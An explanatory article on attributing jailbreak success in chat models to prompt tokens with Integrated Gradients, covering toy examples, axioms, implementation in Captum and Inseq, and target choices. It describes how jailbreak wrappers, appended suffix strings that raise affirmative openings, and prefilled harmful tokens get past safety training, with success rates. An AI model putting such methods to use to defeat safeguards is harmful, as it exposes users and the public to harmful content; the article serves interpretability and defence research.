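# Attributing jailbreak success to input tokens with Integrated Gradients: methods, limits and faithfulness checks

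## What does it mean to say that certain words caused a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained chat model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Token attribution methods score each word or word-piece of a model's input by how much it contributed to the output. For a successful jailbreak, they rank the prompt's words, supposedly with those that contributed most to the harmful reply at the top. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan presented one such method, Integrated Gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG compares a chosen model score on the real prompt with the same score on a neutral reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the prompt's words.

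The ranking's usefulness depends on what "did most" means, and people use the phrase to mean at least four different things. To tell them apart, readers need a rough idea of how a chat model turns a prompt into a reply.

### From prompt to reply

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but tokenizers split text in other languages into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

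For each token the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at the input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as one row of a large matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. A stack of layers then updates these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and at the end the model produces one raw score for every token that could come next. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

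pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and by "the" with a probability of 0.33. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The software repeats these steps to build the full reply. Each new token depends on the prompt and the reply so far, so a few words of agreement at the start can shift the probabilities of all the tokens that follow.

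A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. If two prompts get different replies, the difference comes from their tokens or from random sampling. Words always cause a jailbreak in this limited sense, but it is hard to identify which words.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and attack success rates

Training a model to predict the next token does not make it decline requests, so developers add that behavior later. They first train the model on instructions with suitable responses. They then train it on further examples, from which it learns to refuse harmful requests and still help with harmless ones, as Kumar and Ahuja (2026) describe in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. Let [REQUEST] stand for a plain demand for harmful content. After safety training, the model is very likely to continue [REQUEST] with the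 opening words of a refusal.

An attacker changes those odds by changing the text. In the simplest case, the new prompt has the form [WRAPPER] [REQUEST], where the wrapper is everything the attacker adds, such as a role-play frame or an appended string. Kumar and Ahuja also list attacks that rewrite the request itself, by encoding it or translating it into a language with little training data. The model's input includes tokens that the attacker never typed, too. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt, a text that the developer silently puts before the user's own, and chat models add formatting markers. An attribution method can assign scores to all of these tokens.

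To separate the effect of the request from that of the wrapper, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, put the same 300 harmful requests through 35 attack methods. (They report 10,800 attempts, although 300 × 35 is 10,500.) They tested the resulting prompts on five models and computed the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts whose replies a judge marks as harmful. Their judge was a language model, the HarmBench autograder, which counts a reply as a jailbreak if it fulfils the request, even with caveats, but does not count vague or incoherent replies. The typical attack method had a low ASR, with the median ranging from 2% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 26% on a Mistral model without safety tuning, where the best method exceeded 90%.

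Most wrappers failed most of the time, even on small models, so an explanation of successful jailbreaks covers only the exceptions. The judge determines which prompts count as successes. Kirch and colleagues report high agreement between the autograder and human judgements, but a judge with a stricter rule about caveats would produce a different set of successes.

An ASR also summarizes many attempts and doesn't explain why any one of them worked. Kumar and Ahuja argue that success has to be explained prompt by prompt, because different attacks may work in different ways and the same attack may succeed on one kind of harmful request and fail on another. They study pairs of prompts, each consisting of an original request that the model refused and a jailbreak version of it that the model answered.

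### Four things "caused" can mean

Someone who asks which words made the difference in a pair of prompts like [REQUEST] and [WRAPPER] [REQUEST] may be asking about sensitivity, contribution, necessity or sufficiency.

Sensitivity describes how small changes to the current prompt would affect the model's behaviour. The analyst first picks a target score, a single number that stands for the behaviour, such as the logit of a word that would open a compliant reply. The gradient of that score gives the rate at which the score would change with each number in each token's embedding. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common way to get one figure per token, which is to take the length of that token's part of the gradient. A high figure means that a small change to the token's embedding would change the score a lot.

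An input's contribution is the part of the score's change from a baseline that is due to that input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes contribution from sensitivity with the example of two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a total capital of C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. C is more sensitive to x₂, because an extra dollar there returns 10 dollars, compared with 1.05 for x₁. But if the investor puts 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, x₁ contributes more. Measured from a baseline of zero, it contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and x₂ contributes 10,000. (The second figure is printed as 1,000 in the paper, but this is an error, since the paper's own total is 115,000.)

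Plain gradients are a poor guide to contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) supports this with a regression test, in which the gradient gave variables with a linear effect a relevance of about 1 whatever their values were. IG is meant to measure contribution by averaging gradients along the path from the baseline to the prompt.

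Calling a word important can mean that changing it would change the output (necessity), or that keeping it would keep the output the same even if other words changed (sufficiency). Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, using an example from hate speech detection. In "I hate women", the word "women" is close to necessary for the label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should be far from sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. Both properties can come in degrees. For instance, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures necessity by varying a single feature and counting how often the output flips.

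A toy jailbreak shows all four coming apart. Let the prompt be [WRAPPER A] [WRAPPER B] [REQUEST], and treat each part as one token. Let a, b and r stand for how far each is present, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully there), and let the compliance score be

S = min(1, a + b) × min(1, 2r)

Either half of the wrapper is enough to get the request past the safety training, and without the request there is nothing harmful to comply with. S is 1 when all three parts are present and 0, a refusal, when the request appears alone.

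| Question | Answer for the toy prompt |
|---|---|
| Which tokens is the score sensitive to? | None. Both factors have hit their ceiling, so small changes do nothing. |
| Which tokens contributed, from a baseline of zero? | All three. IG gives the request 0.5 and each half of the wrapper 0.25. |
| Which single tokens were necessary? | Only the request. Without A, B still does the job, and the reverse. |
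| Which tokens were sufficient? | No single one. The request with A is enough, and so is the request with B. |

IG increases all three parts together from 0 to 1. If α is their shared value, the score is 4α² until α reaches 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards. Up to that point, the slope is 4α for the request and 2α for each half of the wrapper. Integrating these slopes from 0 to 0.5 gives 0.5 for the request and 0.25 for each half of the wrapper.

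The formula is invented, but it is easy to imagine long wrappers that make the same point several times and behave in much the same way. A safety engineer who deleted one token at a time would conclude that the wrapper did not matter, but deleting A and B together would bring back the refusal. For this reason, some researchers look for sets of words instead of single ones. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) traces the idea to earlier work on two such sets, the smallest part of an input that preserves the output and the smallest part whose removal destroys it. In the toy prompt, the smallest set that preserves compliance has two tokens, while removing the request alone destroys it. The second result is not very informative, since every jailbreak needs its request, and an analyst will usually care more about which parts of the wrapper mattered.

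Even a better method probably couldn't capture everything we want to know in one score per token. Ancona and colleagues asked whether a method's scores for any group of inputs could always add up to the change that removing the group would cause. For IG and the four other methods they compared, this holds only if the model behaves linearly, with each input contributing the same amount regardless of the others. One number per input isn't enough to record how inputs interact. Chat models are far from linear, so a table of attribution scores has to come with a statement of which question the scores are being used to answer.

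### Convincing and correct are different things

Attribution scores usually appear as a heat map of the prompt, with high-scoring tokens in strong colours. For a successful jailbreak, the map might highlight the role-play phrases and leave the filler words pale. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. This heat map would be plausible, but that doesn't show whether it is faithful.

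Heat maps can help users even if every map is false about what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with these maps than without them, because a sensible-looking map goes with a right answer.

In jailbreak prompts, a plausible map is especially easy to mistake for a faithful one, because odd strings and role-play frames look suspicious to anyone who has heard of jailbreaks. A program that highlighted suspicious-looking words without running the model could produce the same map. Expert inspection does not help either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, a person who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Ancona and colleagues warned in 2017 that viewers favour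 maps that match their expectations over maps from methods that may follow the network more closely. A team that filters out a highlighted phrase on which the model never depended will leave the jailbreak working while believing it is fixed.

The remedy Jacovi and Goldberg describe is to treat a heat map as a claim and test it, for instance by erasing the words it ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. They do not expect any method to pass every such test, because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. A good result on film reviews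 is therefore weak evidence that a method is faithful on jailbreaks.

### Who wants these scores, and who can compute them

Safety engineers want to know which part of a wrapper to train against. Auditors may want to check a developer's explanation of why a safeguard failed, and researchers want to find out whether attacks that look different work alike. Attribution also helps people who build defences understand their own tools. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes a detector that places an affirmative instruction before each incoming prompt. To see what the instruction did, the paper measures its share of the attribution, corrected for length, over the first ten tokens of the reply. The difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts was largest at the first token and smaller when pooled over five or ten tokens.

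Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, because software has to run the prompt forward through the network and then work backward through the same operations. Outsiders can therefore apply IG only to open-weight models, which anyone can download, unless a developer grants them access. Methods that edit the text and observe the output need less access. The one that Balkır and colleagues built needs only the classifier's yes or no.

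Gradient methods are faster than removing tokens one by one, provided the model's weights are available. Removal requires a separate run for each token, and a wrapper can be hundreds of tokens long, whereas the number of passes a gradient method needs does not grow with the length of the input. Ancona and colleagues also point out a drawback, which is that the resulting scores are hard to relate directly to any change in the output. If the model refuses an edited prompt, that shows at least that the edit mattered, whereas an IG score is calculated from inputs that nobody typed.

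## How does Integrated Gradients give each token a score?

IG runs the model on inputs that nobody typed because the gradient at the real prompt can be zero for a token that mattered. The function that rises and then goes flat, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, has this problem. Its formula is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise, has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and 0 beyond it. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is 0, so a plain gradient gives the input a score of 0. Researchers call this flattening "saturation".

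Successful jailbreaks are likely to cause saturation. Suppose a reply can open with only two words, one compliant and one refusing, and the target score is the probability p of the compliant one. The slope of p with respect to the difference between the two logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the words are equally likely (p = 0.5) and 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The gradients are therefore about 25 times smaller in the cases where the wrapper worked best. This shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Saturation deeper in the network is worse because different tokens feed different units there. A token that feeds only saturated units gets a gradient near zero, which pushes it down the ranking.

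One common fix is to multiply the gradient by the input. In a linear model this gives the right answer, the coefficient times the input value, and practitioners have long used these products to debug linear models. But it doesn't solve saturation. In the example above, gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

IG takes the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input and averages them. For the i-th number in the input, the score is

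IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the target score, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The model receives the baseline at α = 0 and the real input at α = 1. In between, every number in the input has moved the same fraction α of the way from its baseline value to its real value, so the path is a straight line. Other paths are possible and give different scores. The integral is the average slope of F along the path. The factor in front is the distance from the baseline to the real input, and multiplying the average slope by this distance gives an amount of change in F.

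In the saturation example, the blend is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

Software can't evaluate the gradient at every α, so it takes m steps and replaces the integral with a sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

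This version takes the gradient at the right-hand end of each step. Other rules take it at different points, and the choice matters more than one might expect.

### What the axioms guarantee

Attribution scores are hard to check because nobody knows the true scores for a large network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not think of an empirical test that would separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or oddities in the edited inputs. They therefore started with properties that any reasonable method should have and looked for a method that has them.

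The first is sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this condition at x = 2 in the example above. A companion condition requires a score of zero for any feature that doesn't affect the model's output.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however their developers wired them. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a guide in the documentation of an open-source library for computing such scores, happens to contain a suitable pair:

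f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both functions return 0 when x₁ is at most 1, and their expressions are equivalent when x₁ is above 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 for both functions. The scores must be the same because the chain rule produces the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps are. Two earlier methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, replace derivatives with finite differences, to which the chain rule does not generally apply. Their scores can therefore depend on implementation details that do not affect the output.

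The third property, completeness, is the one analysts use most. The scores must add up to the difference between the target score at the input and at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof is short. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the target score along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left and, term by term, the sum of the IG scores on the right. The argument requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so the kinks in ReLU networks don't invalidate it. Completeness also implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, so the one that differs must get the entire change in F.

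Completeness lets people treat the scores as shares of a total. For a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

But completeness doesn't guarantee that the total is divided correctly, since a rule that split it equally among all tokens would also be complete. Further axioms, including linearity and symmetry, rule out some alternatives. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the weighted sum of the two models' scores. Symmetry requires that two inputs get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the prompt and the baseline. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only IG preserves symmetry.

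If averages over several paths are allowed, another method also satisfies the axioms. It comes from economics, where it is used to divide the cost of a shared project. It switches features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. IG gives x₁ the whole value of 1, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path. The other method gives each input one half. The paper calls the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, which seems right, since the axioms rule out some bad methods but don't single out a correct one.

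### A two-part prompt worked in full

A small model of a jailbreak shows what the scores look like when the request itself pushes towards refusal. Let r be the presence of the request and w the presence of the wrapper, each from 0 to 1. Let s be the log-odds of complying, which is the logarithm of the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, and suppose that

s = −2r + 3rw

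The request alone gives s = −2, or a 12% chance of compliance. Adding the wrapper raises s to 1, or a 73% chance. If there is no request, s is 0, or a 50% chance, whether or not the wrapper is present. The term 3rw is an interaction, so the wrapper affects s only when the request is present.

The slopes are

∂s/∂r = −2 + 3w and ∂s/∂w = 3r

At the real prompt, where r = w = 1, the gradients are 1 for the request and 3 for the wrapper. Multiplying them by the inputs leaves them unchanged, so gradient times input gives the same scores. These sum to 4, although s has risen by only 1 from the baseline. The sum is 3 too high because both scores include the full interaction, which is worth 3.

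For IG with a baseline of zero, r and w both equal α along the path. The slope for the request is −2 + 3α, which averages −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, and the slope for the wrapper is 3α, which averages 1.5. These averages are the two scores, and they sum to 1, as completeness requires. Each score includes half of the interaction, 1.5, and the request's score also includes the −2 that the request contributes by itself.

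The gradient and Integrated Gradients give the request's score opposite signs, and both are correct. The gradient is positive because, at the real prompt with the wrapper fully in place, slightly increasing the request's input would raise the log-odds. The Integrated Gradients score is negative because, over the whole path, the request lowers the log-odds more than it raises them. Its slope is negative until α reaches two thirds.

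IG scores do not predict the effect of deletion, even in a model this simple. Deleting the wrapper lowers s from 1 to −2, a drop twice the size of the wrapper's score. Deleting the request also lowers s, from 1 to 0, even though its score of −0.5 suggests that removing it would increase compliance. The scores are computed along the path from an empty prompt to the full one, and a different baseline would give different scores.

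The toy model also shows how much error the sum can introduce:

| Calculation | Request | Wrapper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| IG, right-endpoint sum, 10 steps | −0.35 | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| IG, right-endpoint sum, 50 steps | −0.47 | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| IG, midpoint rule, any number of steps | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| IG, exact integral | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With 10 steps, the right-endpoint sum uses α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which average 0.55 instead of the true 0.5. With m steps, the total is 1 + 3/m, so an analyst would need 60 steps to get within 5%. The midpoint rule takes the gradient at the centre of each step. It is exact here because both slopes change linearly with α, so the error in the first half of a step cancels the error in the second half.

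The integral is harder to approximate for real networks, because their slopes jump at kinks. Captum's guide computes scores for f₂ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 2, using 100 steps of a more refined rule, and gets 3.3428 and −1.3371. The exact values are 10/3 and −4/3. The scores are slightly off because the slope jumps from 0 to its final value a third of the way along the path, and a fixed set of points is unlikely to include that exact location. The scores add up to 2.0057 instead of 2, which is harmless here, but a chat model has a great many such kinks and curves, so the error can be larger.

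### From embedding numbers to one score per token

The toy model represented each part of the prompt with a single number, but a chat model represents each token with an embedding, which often holds thousands of numbers. Tokens are discrete, so there is no half a token, and the step that looks up a token's embedding has no gradient. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains that software therefore has to take gradients with respect to the embeddings after the lookup. IG then returns one score for every number in every embedding, and the user has to choose how to combine these into one score per token.

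Adding them up with their signs is the only one of the usual options that preserves completeness. If token t has embedding numbers eₜⱼ and baseline numbers e′ₜⱼ, and Gₜⱼ is the average gradient for that number along the path, the token's score is

Aₜ = Σⱼ (eₜⱼ − e′ₜⱼ) × Gₜⱼ

The token scores Aₜ still sum to F(x) − F(x′). An analyst can add word-piece scores to get a score for each word, and add word scores to get one for the entire wrapper, without changing the total.

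Many studies take absolute values or norms instead. To see what that does, suppose the request and the wrapper in the toy model each have an embedding of two numbers, and that the earlier scores of −0.5 and 1.5 divide as follows:

| | First number | Second number | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | Vector length (L2 norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.39 |
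| Wrapper | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.47 |

The norms don't show that the request pushed towards refusal. They also reverse the ranking by putting the request first, and their totals no longer match any change in the model's output. Taking the absolute value after summing keeps the wrapper first, at 1.5 against 0.5, but still hides the direction of each effect.

The sign of a score matters a lot for jailbreaks, because it shows whether a token pushed toward success or against it. A blunt request for something harmful may well have a large negative score, and a map of absolute values would highlight it as strongly as the role-play frame that overcame it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports a similar case in a model that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina. The interior of the lesions scored negative and the rim positive, and the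 paper concluded that the network was attending to the boundaries. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the entire lesion.

If a token's embedding numbers contribute +5 and −5, their signed sum is 0, and it may seem wrong to call such a token irrelevant. Taking the norm of the individual scores avoids this cancellation but breaks implementation invariance, which IG is designed to satisfy. Single embedding numbers rarely mean anything by themselves, and a developer could rotate the axes of the embedding space and undo the rotation before the first layer without changing the model's replies. The signed sums would also stay the same, because they are dot products, but the norms generally would change.

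Norms make more sense when the only question is how much a word matters. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used the L1 norm of IG scores from three language models as one of several ways to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, used the L2 norm to study gender bias. They had a model translate Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun and one of 49 occupations into English, and tested whether the occupation word got higher scores for jobs with a more lopsided gender balance. The scores rose weakly with the imbalance for plain gradients and gradient times input (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.22), but for IG the correlation was 0.09 and not significant. Because the norms could not be used to tell whether an occupation favoured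 "he" or "she", they compared the scores for the two translations to answer that question.

### The algorithm for a chat model

Someone with access to a model's weights can compute IG scores for a prompt of the form [WRAPPER] [REQUEST] as follows.

1. Write out the input exactly as the model receives it, with the system prompt and the formatting markers, and split it into n tokens.
2. Choose the target score F, for example the log-probability of one particular reply token given everything before it. This choice determines what the scores explain.
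3. Look up the embeddings, which form a table x with n rows of d numbers. Build a baseline table x′ of the same shape, for example all zeros. Any row that is the same in both tables, such as that of a formatting marker, will score zero.
4. Run the model forward on x and on x′, and record F(x) and F(x′).
5. Choose m values of α between 0 and 1. For each of them, feed x′ + α(x − x′) to the model in place of the usual embeddings, run forward to get F, and run backward to get the gradient of F with respect to every number in the table. The model's weights stay as they are.
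6. Average the m gradients, using the weights of the chosen summation rule, and multiply each average by the matching entry of x − x′.
7. Add up the d products in each row. This gives n signed scores, one per token.
8. Add up the n scores and subtract F(x) − F(x′). What remains is the completeness gap. If it is too large, increase m and return to step 5.

With m steps, the procedure takes m + 2 forward passes and m backward passes, or 52 and 50 when m = 50. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000 because it was highly nonlinear. That system was small compared with current chat models, so 50 steps may not be enough for a long jailbreak prompt.

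A 5% gap can also be large compared with the scores of individual tokens. Suppose the target score rises by 10 and the prompt has 400 tokens. The average token then scores 0.025, while a 5% gap is 0.5, the combined score of 20 average tokens. An error of that size may not change the top of the ranking, but it probably makes the middle unreliable.

A small gap also doesn't prove that each score is accurate, since errors can cancel. For s = w² − r² with a baseline of zero, the exact scores at r = w = 1 are 1 and −1. A right-endpoint sum with 10 steps gives 1.1 and −1.1, so both scores are off by 10% even though the gap is zero. A sensible extra check is to double the number of steps and see whether the scores change. Both checks test only whether the software has computed the integral properly, not whether the highlighted tokens drove the reply.

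### How Captum and Inseq do it

Most people will not write this procedure themselves. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, uses 50 steps and Gauss–Legendre quadrature by default. This rule spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that n points give the exact integral of any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1. Captum also offers left, right, midpoint and trapezoid sums. It reports the completeness gap, under the name "convergence delta", only if users request it. Unless users limit the batch size, Captum processes all 50 blended copies of the prompt in one batch, which can exhaust a graphics card's memory when the prompt is long.

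For chat models, Captum has a wrapper that applies IG to the log-probability of each reply token in turn. It sums the scores across each input token's embedding dimensions, keeping their signs, because IG's author does so, according to a comment in the code. It then adds the scores for the separate reply tokens to get scores for the whole reply. With 50 steps and a reply of 25 tokens, this takes 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes. An analyst who needs only the whole-reply scores can instead apply IG once to the sum of the reply tokens' log-probabilities, which a single forward pass over the prompt and finished reply provides. Because IG is linear, this gives the same scores with only 50 forward and 50 backward passes. The wrapper doesn't report the completeness gap, so users have to compute it themselves.

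Two analysts who both report using Captum's "default zero baseline" may have used different baselines, because the default depends on how they pass in the prompt. If they pass embeddings directly to the basic IG function, the default is rows of zeros, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends for text. The chat wrapper starts from token IDs, so Captum fills the baseline with zeros as IDs and then looks up their embeddings. This compares the prompt with repeated copies of the first token in the model's vocabulary, which may be a special marker or an ordinary character.

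Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies the wrapper to a harmless prompt about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and his hobbies. For the reply, which lists golf, hiking and cooking, the token with the highest IG score is "lives", though a reader would sooner expect "lawyer" or the name of the town. The code doesn't specify a baseline, so the score depends on a comparison with token 0. The tutorial doesn't test whether deleting "lives" makes the reply less likely.

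Inseq, a library for models that generate text, uses Captum's code for the integration and can return the gap for every reply token. An example in its documentation uses 300 steps, and in the gender study Sarti and colleagues set the number of steps so that the gap stayed below 0.05. By default, Inseq combines each token's embedding scores with the L2 norm, which hides their direction, but the user can choose the signed sum instead. When Inseq merges several tokens into one span, its default is to keep only the score with the largest absolute value. A word made of two pieces with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore gets 0.6, where a sum would give 1.1. To get the total for a wrapper, the user has to choose the sum for both combining scores and merging tokens.

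The libraries also differ in how they treat the words of the reply that the model has already written. Captum's wrapper puts those words in both the input and the baseline, so they score zero and the prompt tokens share the entire difference in output. Inseq, by Sarti and colleagues, scores them too, because earlier words influence later ones. The two approaches score the same tokens when explaining the first token of a reply. For the twentieth token of a harmful reply, Inseq may assign much of the credit to the model's own opening words of agreement, which would make the jailbreak text that produced those words look less important than it was.

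## Which part of the model's reply should be explained?

IG explains a single target score, but a harmful reply may run to hundreds of tokens. Before running Captum or Inseq on a jailbreak, an analyst therefore has to choose how to reduce the reply to one number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns a text reply into a number. Every scalarizer loses some information about the reply. Two analysts who choose different scalarizers can, without either making a mistake, get different rankings from the same prompt and reply.

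### The first token of the reply

The simplest target is the logit of a word that would open a complying reply:

F(x) = z_comply(x)

A logit means something only in comparison with the other logits. If a change to the prompt raises every logit by 3, softmax returns the same probabilities as before, yet F rises by 3 and IG spreads those 3 points over the tokens. Taking the log-probability removes this problem:

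F(x) = log p_comply(x) = z_comply(x) − log Σⱼ exp zⱼ(x)

It also brings back saturation. In the earlier case of a reply with two possible openings, the slope of log p is 1 − p, which is only 0.01 when p = 0.99.

A more basic problem is that a word can be likely for many reasons unrelated to harm. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last word, "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but doesn't explain why the model wrote "barking" rather than "walking". In a chat prompt, "Sure" is presumably likely in large part because a reply is due and the conversation is in English.

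Yin and Neubig's remedy is to ask why the model predicted one token instead of another. For a jailbreak, the natural pair is a complying word and a refusing one:

F(x) = z_comply(x) − z_refuse(x) = log (p_comply(x) / p_refuse(x))

The two versions are equal because the softmax denominator cancels. The slope with respect to the logit difference is now 1 however confident the model is, so the softmax no longer causes saturation, although layers deeper in the network still can. And since IG is linear, the contrastive scores are simply the scores for one logit minus the scores for the other. In this invented example the prompt has three parts:

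| Part of the prompt | Score for the complying logit | Score for the refusing logit | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer in English | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Wrapper | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Request | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The language instruction raises the logits of the complying and refusing words equally, so it cancels out in the difference between them. The request pushes that difference towards refusal. An analyst who looked only at the complying logit would rank the language instruction first.

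Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attribution with gradient norms, gradient times input and erasure, but not with IG. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and wrote rules to identify the word that determines which sentence is correct, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores generally picked out this word better than the ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. In most cases the advantage grew with the distance between this word and the prediction, which suggests the contrastive approach may help with wrappers that are far from the reply. The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

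The analyst still has to pick the two words. This was easy for some older models because they usually opened their refusals the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A Gemma model opened 96.7% with "I am unable". For a model whose openings vary more, an analyst could add up the probabilities of several complying openings, do the same for several refusing ones, and use the log of the ratio between the two sums.

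### An affirmative opening

A few words of agreement identify a complying reply better than one word does. If a₁, ..., aₖ are the tokens of a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is", the target is

F(x) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ log p(aᵢ | x, a₁, ..., aᵢ₋₁)

This target takes little compute, and the analyst doesn't need a harmful text to calculate it. Token Highlighter, a defence discussed again later, builds its "affirmation loss" on the same idea. Attackers use it too. Qi and colleagues describe attacks that search for a string to append to the request, usually one that makes an affirmative opening as likely as possible. For those attacks, attribution with this target is partly circular, because the string was chosen to raise the same probability. IG would probably give the string a high score whether or not the reply went on to be harmful.

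The opening works as a stand-in for the whole reply because safety training in the models that Qi and colleagues studied acted mainly on the first few tokens. They fed harmful answers to the same models before and after safety training, and found that the next-token probabilities differed most at the start. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when its replies were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Qi and colleagues suggest that training can therefore take a shortcut by teaching a model to open with a refusal and leaving the rest of its behaviour largely unchanged.

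They then did the reverse, starting the safety-trained model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer. They repeated this test after training the model further on a mix of ordinary harmless conversations and 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 classified as harmful.

| Harmful tokens already written | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After the further training |
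|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

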